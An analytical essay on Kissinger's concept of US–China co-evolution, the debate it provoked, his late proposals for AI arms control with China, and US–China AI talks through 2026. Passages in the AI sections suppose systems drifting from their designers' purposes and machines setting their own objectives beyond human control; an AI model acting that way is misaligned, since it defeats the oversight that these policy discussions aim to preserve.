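# Kissinger's idea of US–China co-evolution and its use in thinking about AI talks

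## What Kissinger meant by co-evolution, and what his critics answered

Co-evolution is Henry Kissinger's name for the relationship he thought the United States and China should build. He proposed it in 2011, in the epilogue of his book *On China*. A year later he argued for it more fully in *The Future of U.S.–Chinese Relations*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay that he adapted from the afterword to the book's paperback edition. The word "co-evolution" does not appear in the essay. Kissinger (1923–2023), a German-born political scientist, was national security adviser and secretary of state under Presidents Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford. In his last years he urged Washington and Beijing to negotiate limits on artificial intelligence.

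Kissinger's views on China carried weight largely because of his secret trip to Beijing in July 1971, when the two countries had been without diplomatic relations for about twenty years. During an announced tour of Asia, he feigned illness in Pakistan and disappeared for 48 hours to fly to Beijing. According to the book extract in the Foreign Policy Association's *Henry Kissinger on China's Past and Future*, in Washington only Nixon and Kissinger's chief aide knew the real purpose. At his first meeting with Premier Zhou Enlai, according to the National Security Archive, Kissinger disavowed Taiwanese independence and committed the United States to withdrawing two-thirds of its forces from the island once the Vietnam War ended. Nixon visited China in February 1972. The two governments went on to contain the Soviet Union together, which Project Syndicate's *Should China Be Contained?* (2011)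 calls "a major Cold War realignment".

The Soviet collapse took away the shared enemy. Co-evolution was Kissinger's suggestion for what might hold the relationship together without one.

### The definition, part by part

In a passage that the Foreign Policy Association reproduces, Kissinger wrote that the right label for the US–China relationship is "less partnership than 'co-evolution.'" Under co-evolution, each country pursues its "domestic imperatives", the two cooperate "where possible", and they "adjust their relations to minimize conflict".

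Under co-evolution, each government puts its work at home first, which is what Kissinger meant by domestic imperatives. For China, he had in mind the gap between the rich coast and the poor interior, the ageing of a society of one-child families, and the movement of hundreds of millions of people into cities. For the United States, he named worn-out infrastructure, too little attention to research, and a government that seemed not to function. He blamed these American failings, more than Chinese arms, for the shift in relative power. Neither country therefore has to change its political system before co-evolution can start.

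Cooperation "where possible" is a modest requirement. The two sides look for complementary interests without endorsing all of each other's aims or assuming that their interests are identical.

Adjustment is the demanding part, and Kissinger illustrated the need for it in an interview with *Fortune* (Serwer, 2011). Within a short period, the United States agreed to an arms deal with Taiwan, the president met the Dalai Lama, and the Treasury pressed China over its currency. Americans saw separate decisions that happened to coincide, but Chinese officials, who in Kissinger's view look at a situation as a whole, saw a single plan to keep China down. Adjusting would mean anticipating such readings and sometimes acting differently because of them. Kissinger is slightly more specific in the 2012 essay, where he asks each side to allow for the other's "nightmares". China's is a ring of foreign forces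 around its borders, and by his reckoning it went to war over that prospect in 1950, 1962, 1969 and 1979. America's is a bloc that shuts it out of Asia.

The definition gives no rule for deciding who adjusts, and by how much, when the aims themselves collide. Kissinger partly admitted this. He told Serwer that the two governments had become good at settling immediate issues and writing communiqués, but had little between short-term tactics and abstract principle. Asked whether co-evolution was his own idea or a description of something already under way, he answered, "Really both." That makes the idea hard to test, because a breakdown in relations would count against the description, but a defender could always say that the governments had failed to follow the proposal. Kissinger was clear that co-evolution required both sides to share the view, because the United States could not do it alone.

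Kissinger's larger goal was what he called a Pacific Community, a region to which the United States, China and other states would all belong and whose peaceful development they would share. He sketched the idea in a 2009 newspaper article, *Making Common Cause*, before he adopted the term co-evolution. His model was the institutions that the United States helped to set up around the Atlantic in the 1950s, which gave formerly warring countries a way to manage their affairs jointly. He wanted similar institutions in the Pacific before opposing blocs formed on its two shores. By 2012 he saw a possible first step in the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade pact then under negotiation. But he noted that the American terms for Chinese entry sometimes seemed to require changes in China's domestic structure, and that Beijing might therefore see the pact as an attempt to isolate it.

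Co-evolution differs from several arrangements with which it is easily confused. A partnership presumes common purposes, and Kissinger thought the two countries had too few. In the 2009 article he had rejected a "G-2", in which Washington and Beijing would jointly manage the world, because excluded countries might retreat into "rigid nationalism". Containment, the Cold War policy of blocking a rival's expansion by military, economic and diplomatic pressure, assumes that other countries can shun the rival without much loss. Few countries outside the Soviet bloc had much at stake in trade with Moscow, whereas China was a principal trading partner of all its neighbours and of the United States. These economic ties also distinguish co-evolution from détente, the easing of tension with the Soviet Union that Kissinger pursued in the 1970s. Détente dealt mainly with arms and diplomacy between two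 largely separate economies. China in 2009 held nearly $1 trillion in US Treasury debt, so American inflation was a Chinese problem too, and much of what the two governments would have to adjust was ordinary economic policy.

### The Crowe Memorandum

Kissinger titled the epilogue of *On China* "Does History Repeat Itself?", referring to the rivalry between Britain and Germany before 1914. In 1907 Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, wrote a memorandum on Germany's growing navy. According to a Deccan Herald review of the book, Crowe held that Germany had an interest in building "as powerful a navy as she can afford", and that this would bring it into "objective" conflict with the British Empire whatever German diplomats said or did.

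If Crowe was right, assurances from Berlin were worthless, because the threat lay in the ships. Kissinger worried about what happens when both sides reason this way. Each takes precautions against the other's strength and reads the other's precautions as proof of hostility, so diplomacy can reassure neither. He saw a "Crowe school of thought" in the United States, whose members regard China's rise as incompatible with the American position in the Pacific. In the 2012 essay he described its Chinese counterpart, people who see America as a wounded superpower bent on thwarting any challenger and conclude that cooperation only serves to neutralise China.

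Unlike Crowe, Kissinger took intentions into account when he assessed China's military build-up. He wrote that it would be odd if the world's second-largest economy did not turn some of its wealth into arms. For him, the important questions were whether the build-up had a limit and what China would use it for. Since the answers depend on China's intentions, talks might influence the outcome.

### Four premises

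Kissinger never numbered his reasons, but the book and the essay rest on four:

1. Neither country can remove the other from Asia or from the world order.
2. A major war would cost both more than either could gain.
3. Some interests are shared, and the two can pursue them in spite of their rivalry.
4. Leaders can hold domestic pressure in check, and have time to adjust.

Kissinger relied mostly on geography to argue that neither country can remove the other. China has Russia to its north, Japan and South Korea to its east, Vietnam and India to its south, and Indonesia and Malaysia nearby. Each has a military tradition, and a militant China would drive at least some of them together. But these countries do not want to join an American campaign against Beijing either. He quoted a senior Indonesian official's request to an American counterpart: "Don't leave us, but don't make us choose."

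Andrew Nathan, a political scientist at Columbia University, thought that both Kissinger and Aaron Friedberg, Kissinger's most persistent critic, exaggerated Chinese power. If Nathan is right, the United States is in less danger of losing its place in Asia than either man supposed, and has less reason to make room for China or to be alarmed by it. *Primacy or World Order?* (Khong 2014), a review of three books on the rivalry, cites a similar judgment by the Beijing scholar Yan Xuetong, who wrote in 2006 that China was inferior to the United States in every aspect of military, political and economic power. But Friedberg and the Australian strategist Hugh White both pointed to China's growing ability to keep American ships and aircraft away from its coast, and White argued that the forces a country owns matter less than what it can do with them at the place in dispute.

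Kissinger met little opposition on the cost of war. He wrote that the leaders of 1914 would hardly have gone to war so blithely had they known what the world would look like at the end, and that leaders of nuclear powers can have no such illusions. The survivors of a Chinese-American war would be exhausted and would still have to build an order that includes both countries, which is the task they face now. That makes a war senseless, but not necessarily unlikely. In a scenario of White's that Khong recounts, China clashes with Vietnam or the Philippines over islets in the South China Sea. The United States is drawn in because its allies would otherwise doubt its word, and Beijing cannot back down without losing its standing as a great power. The result is a major war, because both governments care about looking reliable even though neither cares much about the islets.

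In 2009 Kissinger listed energy, nuclear proliferation and climate change as shared interests. Later experience gave him some support. Thomas Christensen and Patricia Kim credit American diplomacy with getting a reluctant China to help reduce violence in Sudan, push Iran towards a nuclear deal and press North Korea to resume talks. They were writing in Wang, Roy and colleagues' *Did America Get China Wrong?* (2018), a set of short replies in *Foreign Affairs* to an attack on past China policy. Even Friedberg allowed that some cooperation was possible, though he expected the room for it to shrink as China grew stronger.

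The premise about leaders is the most open to doubt. Kissinger observed that American politicians attack China for domestic reasons even when they intend a moderate policy, and that the Chinese are bound to ask whether hostile words will eventually require hostile acts. The record reassured him. He told Serwer that all eight administrations that had dealt with China since Nixon took office had come to accept the importance of a cooperative relationship, including Ronald Reagan's and Bill Clinton's, which had started out differently but came round within two years. He also said that he had promoted the book on scores of radio call-in shows and could not remember one question from a caller friendly to China. He expected the 2012 presidential campaign to make matters worse, and thought the incoming leaders around Xi Jinping would be "more muscular" than their predecessors even as they explored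 a partnership.

### Friedberg's objection and Kissinger's reply

Friedberg, a Princeton professor who had advised Vice President Dick Cheney on national security, reviewed *On China* in *The Unrealistic Realist* (The New Republic, August 2011). Kissinger had described the rivalry between Britain and Germany before 1914 as a tragedy of mutual suspicion. Friedberg replied that the Germans did have aggressive aims and that the British had little choice but to react. He argued that the British had, if anything, reacted too timidly, which makes the period a warning against doing too little. A firmer commitment to defend France and the Low Countries, backed by a larger army, might have deterred the German attack.

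Friedberg's argument leads to a policy similar to Crowe's, but it depends on China's intentions, whereas Crowe thought Germany's hardly mattered. Friedberg found evidence of those intentions in China's conduct. Kissinger had speculated that a highly competitive China would push American power away from its borders, limit the reach of the US Navy and reduce America's weight in diplomacy. Friedberg thought this was a fair account of what Beijing was already doing. Khong doubted it, writing that if China's assertiveness in its maritime disputes was meant to displace the United States, the strategy was "remarkably incompetent", since it helped bring about the "pivot", the Obama administration's shift of attention and forces to Asia.

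Friedberg's more important argument in the review was that the Communist Party's wish to stay in power shapes all its policies. China's rulers believe that the United States ultimately wants elected leaders to replace them, and he conceded that they "are not entirely mistaken". This fear makes them want to weaken American alliances and push American forces back. He thought Americans might give up their leading position in Asia to a democratic China but would resist an authoritarian one. Reassurance could not end a rivalry with these causes, he argued, and a stable Pacific Community "will remain a pipe dream" while one party rules in Beijing.

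He also doubted that Chinese leaders could restrain nationalism at home. Schools had taught "patriotic education" since the early 1990s, and weak civilian leaders, afraid to look soft, made decisions by bargaining with one another. He wrote that the days when a single strongman could reverse the country's course were "gone forever". That forecast was wrong, because Xi has since concentrated power to a degree that few observers expected in 2011, and a Chinese leader may now be able to overrule nationalist opinion. Friedberg's doubts have held up better on whether Xi wants to do so.

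Khong's tally of the factors in Friedberg's book on the rivalry shows how much of the dispute depends on regime type. Friedberg named five factors that favour cooperation: trade, the chance of Chinese democracy, international institutions, common threats and nuclear weapons. He judged them weaker than two that favour conflict, the narrowing gap in power and the difference in political systems. White, who left the political system out of his analysis, favoured sharing power with China. The weighing is crude, but it shows where the two sides disagree. Kissinger's argument will seem naive to someone who thinks that China's form of government drives its foreign policy, but will have much to offer someone who thinks that any large, rising country would behave much as China does.

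Kissinger answered Friedberg by name in 2012. He quoted Friedberg's view that the aim of American strategy "[should be] to hasten a revolution, albeit a peaceful one" that would leave a liberal democracy in China. Kissinger replied that a systematic effort to do this would probably backfire. Most Chinese would see it in nationalist terms and remember earlier foreign interventions, and it would isolate the liberals it was supposed to help. He argued that the United States should keep speaking up for human rights but had to distinguish between "the realizable and the absolute", and that it could not cut its defence budget while pursuing unlimited ideological aims.

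There is evidence for the claim that pressure backfires. In 1993 the Clinton administration made China's trade status depend on its human rights record, and later had to drop the condition. But in his reply in Wang and colleagues, J. Stapleton Roy, then the American ambassador in Beijing, blames the failure more on infighting in Washington than on Chinese obstinacy, so the episode supports Kissinger less than it first appears to. Friedberg accepted that this pressure had not worked, but added that twenty years of unconditional economic engagement had not liberalised China either.

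Kissinger's reply also leaves part of Friedberg's argument unanswered. Kissinger inserted the words "should be" himself. In The New Republic, Friedberg had made the less dramatic recommendation that the United States and its allies preserve a favourable balance of power while they waited for China to liberalise. A reader can agree with Kissinger that outside pressure for democracy is futile and still agree with Friedberg that the rivalry will last as long as the Party does. Kissinger's better answer is that, whatever Beijing may want, geography has given it neighbours strong enough to make domination very difficult. But this argument relies on a balance of power to restrain China, which is close to what Friedberg was asking for.

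### Time, and competition of a milder kind

Khong, then a professor of international relations at Oxford, thought the two countries had time to adjust and that both could benefit from it, whereas Friedberg and White wrote as if time were running out. He argued that China's best chance of displacing the United States was to keep growing at 6 to 8 percent a year for another quarter of a century, which required a peaceful region and gave its leaders good reason not to hurry. Mao Zedong had told Kissinger in 1973 that Taiwan could wait a hundred years. The United States, meanwhile, had wealth, alliances, a culture of innovation and a set of international rules that mostly favoured it. Delay would test whether China could keep up its growth, and might let its expanding middle class press for democracy, which would address Friedberg's main objection. A contest lasting decades would also let both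 governments try policies to soften it, such as joint work on energy and terrorism in Central Asia and the Middle East. Khong thought this left room for the co-evolution Kissinger had described.

This is probably the best defence of Kissinger's fourth premise, but patience makes sense for each side only while each believes that waiting will not ruin its position. Khong's example of Taiwan shows how quickly such a belief can weaken. He wrote when a president friendly to Beijing governed the island and relations were calm; in 2016 voters replaced that government with one that Beijing distrusted. Khong also did not promise that the two countries' interests would converge. He asked which side would manage its own affairs better, and noted that the American government shutdown of October 2013 had just forced President Obama to miss a summit in Asia.

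Wang Jisi, a leading Chinese scholar of the United States at Peking University, reached a similar reading. Writing in *Foreign Affairs* in 2018, he quoted Kissinger's definition and added that co-evolution "also means 'benign competition'", a contest over which country can better handle its domestic affairs and satisfy its citizens. This reading fits Kissinger's emphasis on domestic imperatives and has the merit of being open about rivalry. However, it goes beyond what Kissinger wrote and leaves out the hard cases, such as the ships in the South China Sea, where the competition is not about satisfying citizens and can threaten other countries.

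Wang was not optimistic about the near future. American "hard realists" worried by China's military conduct and liberals dismayed by its repression now agreed that China was a strategic competitor. Business deals and educational exchanges were suffering, and he feared that this deterioration, unlike earlier crises, might last. Friedberg, writing in the same issue, argued that events had "decisively disproved" those who expected engagement to liberalise China, though Kissinger's case had never depended on liberalisation. By then the Trump administration had withdrawn the United States from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which Kissinger had seen as a possible first step towards a Pacific Community.

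## What Kissinger wrote about AI and China, 2021–2024

Kissinger became interested in artificial intelligence late and, by his own account, by accident. He was trying to avoid a lecture on the subject when Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, stood in the doorway and urged him to go back in. He told the story in December 2021 in a public conversation with Schmidt, held as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology*.

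By then he had already connected AI with China in an interview he gave at 97 to the German newspaper *Die Welt*, reported in the South China Morning Post's *Kissinger warns China and US to guard against all-out artificial intelligence conflict*. Even if both countries could in theory win a contest over AI, he said, they should limit it "by some kind of understanding". The United States had to keep an adequate defence and prevent Chinese hegemony, but its goal after that should still be "coexistence" with a country of that size. This applies the first premise of co-evolution, that neither country can remove the other, to AI.

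### *The Age of AI* and the trouble with deterrence

Kissinger wrote *The Age of AI* (2021) with Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist at MIT. Much of its argument about war concerns deterrence, discouraging an attack by threatening harm far greater than any gain. Deterrence works only if each side can estimate the other's capabilities and likely response, and disarmament depends on the same kind of estimate. According to Gizmodo, the three warned that AI undermines the basis of both.

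Part of the trouble is that nobody can count AI, whereas nuclear technology, Kissinger told the Council audience, was large and countable. Gardels's *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy* contrasts missile silos and ships with computer networks that serve civilian life and can also launch attacks from untraceable addresses. Kissinger and his co-authors asked at what point superiority in such capabilities would stop making a difference, and how far behind a country could fall before it mattered in a crisis. A government that cannot answer these questions has reason to keep building such capabilities.

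AI systems are also opaque, even to the people who make them. Kissinger's favourite example was a chess program that played against itself for a few hours and found strategies that human players had never used. He worried that such a system, given a goal by people, might depart very slightly from their purpose at first and be far from it five years later.

Speed makes both problems worse. Schmidt was most concerned about weapons that fire as soon as a computer detects an attack, because the computer may be wrong and a cyberwar may leave no time for a person to check. *Newsweek* published an extract from the book's chapter on war as "Machines Don't Blink" (Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher, 2021). The title suggests that brinkmanship becomes more dangerous because it relies on somebody losing their nerve, which machines don't do.

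The authors wanted the leaders of rival countries to talk to each other regularly. In the passages Gardels quotes, they also asked the leading powers to compare their military doctrines, protect nuclear command systems against cyberattack, and agree on ways to slow irrevocable decisions in a crisis enough for people to think. They also wanted the major AI powers to use diplomacy and the threat of force to stop others from acquiring the technology for "unacceptably destructive purposes".

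At the Council event Kissinger said that talks with China about restraints had not even begun. Asked whether China's leaders were open to them, he answered, "I don't know." He also raised a difficulty with his own proposal, which is that a government that warns its adversary about a dangerous capability may be teaching it about one it had not yet developed.

Speaking about commerce that day, Kissinger said that no country would accept another's monopoly in a major technology, so the United States and China needed a relationship in which each could develop "some significant capacity, but not a dominant capacity". He did not say how they might arrange this, but it is the closest he came in 2021 to explaining what mutual adjustment over AI would involve. Schmidt had a different emphasis, telling the same audience that the United States should be the first to build a machine that thinks as well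 as a person, so that no other country could use one against it. Kissinger also wanted to prevent any rival from gaining hegemony, but he thought a technological lead decided little unless the country that held it could explain what it was for.

### The 1914 comparison returns

Kissinger spoke to journalists from The Economist for more than eight hours in late April 2023, a few weeks before his hundredth birthday. In the transcript, *A conversation with Henry Kissinger* (2023), he said the United States and China were in "the classic pre-World War One situation", in which neither had much room for political concessions and any disturbance of the balance could be catastrophic.

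He had used the same period in *On China* to show how suspicion breeds more suspicion. Now he put more weight on leaders losing control. Speaking at The Economic Club of New York (2023) that May, he told his listeners to read about July 1914, when by his account no country intended to go to war. He also told them about 1916, when the leading powers would have accepted peace without victory but did not know how to turn back after so many deaths. Friedberg, who held that Germany had aggressive aims, would reject the account of July 1914. The lesson of 1916 still holds if he is right, because a government that started a war on purpose can also be unable to stop it.

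Kissinger told The Economist that two powers like the United States and China would once have been bound to fight, but that this was "not a normal circumstance, because of mutually assured destruction and artificial intelligence". Mutually assured destruction means that each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. On AI, he argued that limits of geography and accuracy had always prevented a country from destroying all its opponents, but that those limits had gone. He said weapons could now recognise their own targets. Military doctrine required a human in the chain of decision, but he thought this would not always be possible in practice.

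Kissinger gave nuclear weapons and AI as a single reason for restraint. But nuclear weapons give leaders a strong motive to avoid war, while AI, by his own account, takes away some of the time and knowledge they need to act on that motive. He came closer to this distinction in a CBS interview the same month. *Henry Kissinger says he wants to call attention to the dangers of A.I.* (Bove, 2023) quotes him as saying that AI's speed would make it "problematical in crisis situations". He added that in earlier arms races, one could at least form plausible theories about how to prevail.

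Kissinger told The Economist that the American and Chinese presidents should meet and, instead of reciting grievances, agree that their own countries were the greatest dangers to peace. Each would appoint a small group of advisers with rapid access to the other's group, and the presidents would review the work once or twice a year. They would quietly lower the rhetoric on Taiwan, then take "baby steps towards arms control", with each side showing the other some material about its new capabilities. For the American group he suggested William Burns, then director of the CIA, along with an academic and a technologist such as Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft. He doubted that climate change, which he had listed as a shared interest in 2009, would do much to build confidence.

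An anecdote from the 1970s shows how hard even small steps can be. Kissinger was negotiating with the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and began to describe the capabilities of various weapons. The Soviet minister of production made such a noise that his colleagues took him out. When they brought him back and Kissinger resumed, the minister had a second fit. Kissinger later wondered whether Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, had known what his country's weapons could do. Kissinger expected AI's capabilities to be even harder to explain, because its builders had not foreseen what their machines would be able to do.

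Kissinger knew of the objection that China would learn more from such exchanges than it gave away. He replied that the approach might fail, and that the United States therefore had to be strong enough to survive if it did.

### "The Path to AI Arms Control"

Kissinger made his fullest argument for talks with China about AI in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, which *Foreign Affairs* published on October 13, 2023, less than seven weeks before he died. He wrote it with Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, after two years of discussions with technology industry leaders.

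They began with the steps Washington and Moscow had taken to reduce nuclear danger while trying to defeat each other. Neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. Each guarded its arsenal against rogue actors and told the other how it did so, because a weapon stolen from one could be used against the other. Once neither could attack without being destroyed itself, both learned to hold back. Some limits were tacit, such as not interfering with each other's surveillance, while treaties banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, restricted missile defences in 1972, capped and later cut the number of launchers, and eliminated intermediate-range missiles in 1987. They singled out the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968 as particularly important. Under it, 186 countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons.

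Before countries could negotiate arms control treaties, strategists had to work out the difference between a first and a second strike, and what a country needed to be sure it could retaliate. Kissinger had told the Council audience that university seminars produced many of the concepts behind arms control, and that nothing similar existed for AI.

This history is less encouraging than Kissinger and Allison made it sound. In 1946 the United States proposed handing all atomic weapons to a United Nations authority. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and the two countries' arsenals later exceeded 60,000 weapons at their heights. Restraint came mostly after the arms race, whereas Kissinger and Allison wanted restraint on AI before a race. Kissinger had also conceded to The Economist that the long avoidance of nuclear war "was never explicitly negotiated", which makes it hard to know how much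 the treaties contributed to it.

Kissinger and Allison were careful to say that AI was not a second chapter of the nuclear age. They named three differences:

1. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, but private companies lead in AI. The companies compete fiercely and will give too little weight to national interests when they trade risk against reward.
2. Nuclear weapons are physical objects that a rival can count. AI is digital, its main advances happen in people's minds and in laboratories, and outsiders can hardly observe its deployment.
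3. Arms control took decades, while AI moves too fast for lengthy negotiations. Governments have to agree on restraints before they build AI into their security systems and before machines begin to set their own objectives, which some experts expected within five years.

The biggest weakness in their case is that AI is hard to observe. They wrote that limits on nuclear weapons emerged where each side could verify what the other was doing, but they offered no way for either country to check the other's AI. The article does contain elements of a partial answer. Training the most advanced systems takes enormous computing capacity, which is physical, and they wanted American rules to require continuous assessment of it. But they did not propose that the two countries assess each other's computing capacity.

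They also rejected three more drastic ideas: Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause in AI development, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to abolish AI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus's demand for a global governmental body to control it. They argued that all three repeat nuclear-era proposals that failed because they required leading states to give up sovereignty. No great power has ever forgone a new technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival, and even Britain and France, which had American protection, built their own nuclear weapons.

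That is a strong argument against abolition and against expecting either country to stop alone, but a weaker one against a joint pause. In the 1972 treaty, two rivals agreed to restrict missile defences that each might have wanted, and neither gave up its sovereignty by signing. A joint pause would be hard to verify, but so would the limits that Kissinger and Allison hoped to negotiate.

They wanted to start with China because, in their view, only the United States and China had the talent, research institutes and computing capacity to train the most sophisticated models. This gave the two countries "a narrow window of opportunity" to set guidelines. China still lagged in advanced semiconductors. The claim that only two countries could train such models matters because a bargain between them achieves little if a third can build the same systems. Kissinger had told The Economist that each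 of the largest models cost a billion dollars, so there could be perhaps ten in the world. If the cost falls or other countries catch up, the United States and China will lose the opportunity to set guidelines between themselves.

Kissinger and Allison proposed steps at home and abroad:

- AI companies would each set up a group to study the human and geopolitical effects of their work. The president and Congress would create a national commission of nonpartisan former leaders to recommend mandatory safeguards, including tests for extreme risks before a company releases a model.
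- President Joe Biden and Xi would talk privately about AI, perhaps just after the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco that November. Each would explain how he personally judged the risks, what his country was doing about catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting dangers.
- The two leaders would create an advisory group of American and Chinese scientists and other thinkers on the model of Track II diplomacy, in which unofficial experts talk without formally representing their governments.
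- Formal negotiations would follow, at first among countries with advanced AI programmes, and would lead to an international framework and an agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The proposed agency is consistent with their rejection of a world authority. The 1946 plan would have made an international body the only owner of atomic weapons, whereas the existing nuclear agency works with states that keep their own programmes. But the article proposes a process and specifies almost no limits, and it does not identify which systems the two countries should refrain from building.

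### *Genesis*, and coevolution of another kind

*Genesis*, which Kissinger wrote with Schmidt and Craig Mundie, a longtime Microsoft executive, came out in November 2024, a year after his death. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Schmidt and Mundie finished it at his dying request. According to EDRM's *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book*, Schmidt has said that Kissinger led the writing and completed the last chapter in the week before he died. Both accounts can be true, but together they make it unsafe to credit any particular sentence to Kissinger alone.

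The book treats rivalry between states as a security dilemma, in which the steps a country takes to protect itself make its rivals feel less safe and provoke them to do the same. Vandenbroeck's *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reproduces an extract that *Foreign Affairs* published. The book argues that whoever first acquired an AI more intelligent than a human would want to stop anyone else from doing so, and would assume that its rival was thinking the same way. It might secretly sabotage the rival's programme, as the Stuxnet computer worm reportedly damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.

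Neither side would know whether it was ahead or behind. Laboratories might stop publishing, though that can also reveal a secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the United States was building a bomb because American and British papers on atomic fission had stopped appearing. One breakthrough could erase even a lead of several months. The authors expected frightened governments to put speed and secrecy ahead of safety.

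*Genesis* describes a more extreme form of the mutual suspicion that Kissinger discussed in *On China*. Crowe had judged Germany by its ships, but *Genesis* argues that AI will make weapons so precise and destructive that war will depend mainly on an adversary's intentions. That ought to favour diplomacy, which is how governments learn about intentions. Yet the same extract imagines leaders who can no longer trust their best intelligence, and such leaders would struggle to believe anything they heard in a negotiation.

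According to Russia Matters' *AI in the Context of Great Power Competition* (2024), the book's remedy is a negotiating process between Washington and Beijing, like the one with Moscow in the Cold War. In *AI at the Crossroads of Geopolitics and Governance*, Coleman writes that Kissinger hoped for rules like the nuclear nonproliferation treaties, while his two technologist co-authors warned that AI moves too fast for such rules. This contrast seems overstated, since Kissinger had put his name to the same warning in 2023.

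*Genesis* also has a section called "Coevolution: Artificial Humans", which is about people and machines. According to The Washington Times, Kissinger and his co-authors asked how human beings should live once they are no longer the main actors on the planet. One answer is to change people, by linking brains to computers or even by creating a hereditary line of humans designed to work with AI. They considered such redesign undesirable because it could split humanity into lines of very unequal power and leave people dependent on a "foreign" intelligence. They preferred to make machines more like humans. A review of *Genesis* on the website GreaterWrong quotes their question: "Will we become more like them, or will they become more like us?"

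In his 2011 idea of co-evolution, Kissinger wanted the United States and China to adjust their relations while each kept its own character. In the human–machine coevolution described in *Genesis*, the parties themselves change, and one of them may come to surpass the other. *Genesis* also holds that no culture should dictate the morality of the machines on which another relies, so each country's AI would have to learn that country's rules. This faintly resembles Kissinger's old objection to remaking China in America's image, but it is not a plan for relations between the two countries.

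### Did Kissinger connect the two ideas?

The word "co-evolution" does not appear in Kissinger and Allison's 2023 article, in the passages on rivalry that Gardels quotes from *The Age of AI*, in the Council conversation, or in the interview with The Economist, where Kissinger asked whether the United States and China could "coexist". It is therefore an inference to say that his AI proposals apply the idea of co-evolution.

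Much of Kissinger's thinking carried over from 2011. He still used 1914 as a warning, assumed that the two countries would remain rivals and had to restrain themselves, and relied on leaders to change the direction of events. Track II diplomacy was already familiar, but the advisory group would help fill the gap between tactics and principle that he had complained of in 2011.

Kissinger's model for AI, however, was new. Much of the adjustment under co-evolution would have concerned trade and money. For AI, he borrowed arms control, the main instrument of the US–Soviet relationship. He also gave the two powers a larger role than before. He had rejected a "G-2" in 2009, but he now wanted Washington and Beijing to set the first guidelines, with a wider order to come later. He did not mention a Pacific Community.

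The deadline is an even bigger change, because co-evolution assumed that both countries could wait. In December 2021 Schmidt guessed that machines might begin to set their own goals in about fifteen years. Less than two years later, Kissinger and Allison cited experts who thought this likely within five years, which would give the two governments until about 2028 to agree on limits.

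## How US–China AI talks since 2023 compare with his proposals

Biden and Xi met in November 2023, about a month after Kissinger and Allison had urged them in an article to discuss AI around the time of that summit. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), the two governments recognised a need for formal talks on AI's risks and opportunities. The summit was already approaching when the article came out, so the timing is weak evidence that Kissinger influenced either government.

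### Geneva and the gap that followed

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Ryan Hass, a former American official who directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, called them "shambolic" in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026). He blamed poor preparation, which left the two delegations with different ideas of the agenda and of what they could achieve.

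The delegations were also badly matched. Washington sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing's team included political and foreign policy officials. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says the conversation drifted into politics and trade. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that several Chinese technology and planning agencies took part in a supporting role, so the two sides' different purposes may have been more of a problem than a lack of expertise. Beijing seemed to treat the talks as one part of a steadier relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

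A second round seemed likely after Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, met the American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, in Beijing in late August 2024. China's press release, translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, pointed to another AI dialogue, but the second round did not take place under Biden. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called it "remarkable" that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks. That gap was nearly half of the five years that Kissinger and Allison had thought might be left for agreeing on limits.

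Biden and Xi did produce one statement in the interval, affirming in November 2024 "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." MacCarthy and Schonander point out that this was not a formal agreement. Neither country made its own restraint conditional on the other's. Each government thought the policy sensible for its own reasons, and the diplomats negotiated only when and where to announce it together.

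It is still the most specific sentence the two governments have published together on AI. Kissinger valued the tacit limits of the Cold War and would not have minded the statement's informality. But it is much harder to verify than those limits were, because satellites can count missile silos but cannot show whether a general or a computer program is advising on the missiles' use.

### From Beijing to Washington, 2026

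The talks revived after Anthropic, an American company, alarmed both governments. On April 7, 2026, it announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software, and that the company would not release the model publicly. Anthropic shared Mythos with selected organisations, none of them Chinese, so that they could repair their systems, and its chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. MacCarthy and Schonander regard this episode as the turning point.

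Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May. Afterwards Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping AI models away from "nonstate actors". On May 19 the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, which is a broader description and does not mention a protocol. Bessent's description is closer to the Cold War exchanges on guarding weapons that Kissinger and Allison took as a model.

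American specialists disagreed about how much to ask of the new talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development, with "modest constraints" on American capabilities in return. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thought the two governments could build a mechanism for managing crises and define red lines on issues such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander thought even this was too ambitious. They wanted officials to compare methods of testing and controlling models, without either side making its safety measures conditional on a concession from the other.

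McGuire's position is the closest to Kissinger's, because Kissinger and Allison expected formal negotiations to follow the first conversations. MacCarthy and Schonander make a good case for starting small, given what happened in Geneva. Their method suits risks that each government would want to reduce regardless of what the other did. It is less useful when one country would hold back only if its rival did too, which is the problem arms control is meant to address.

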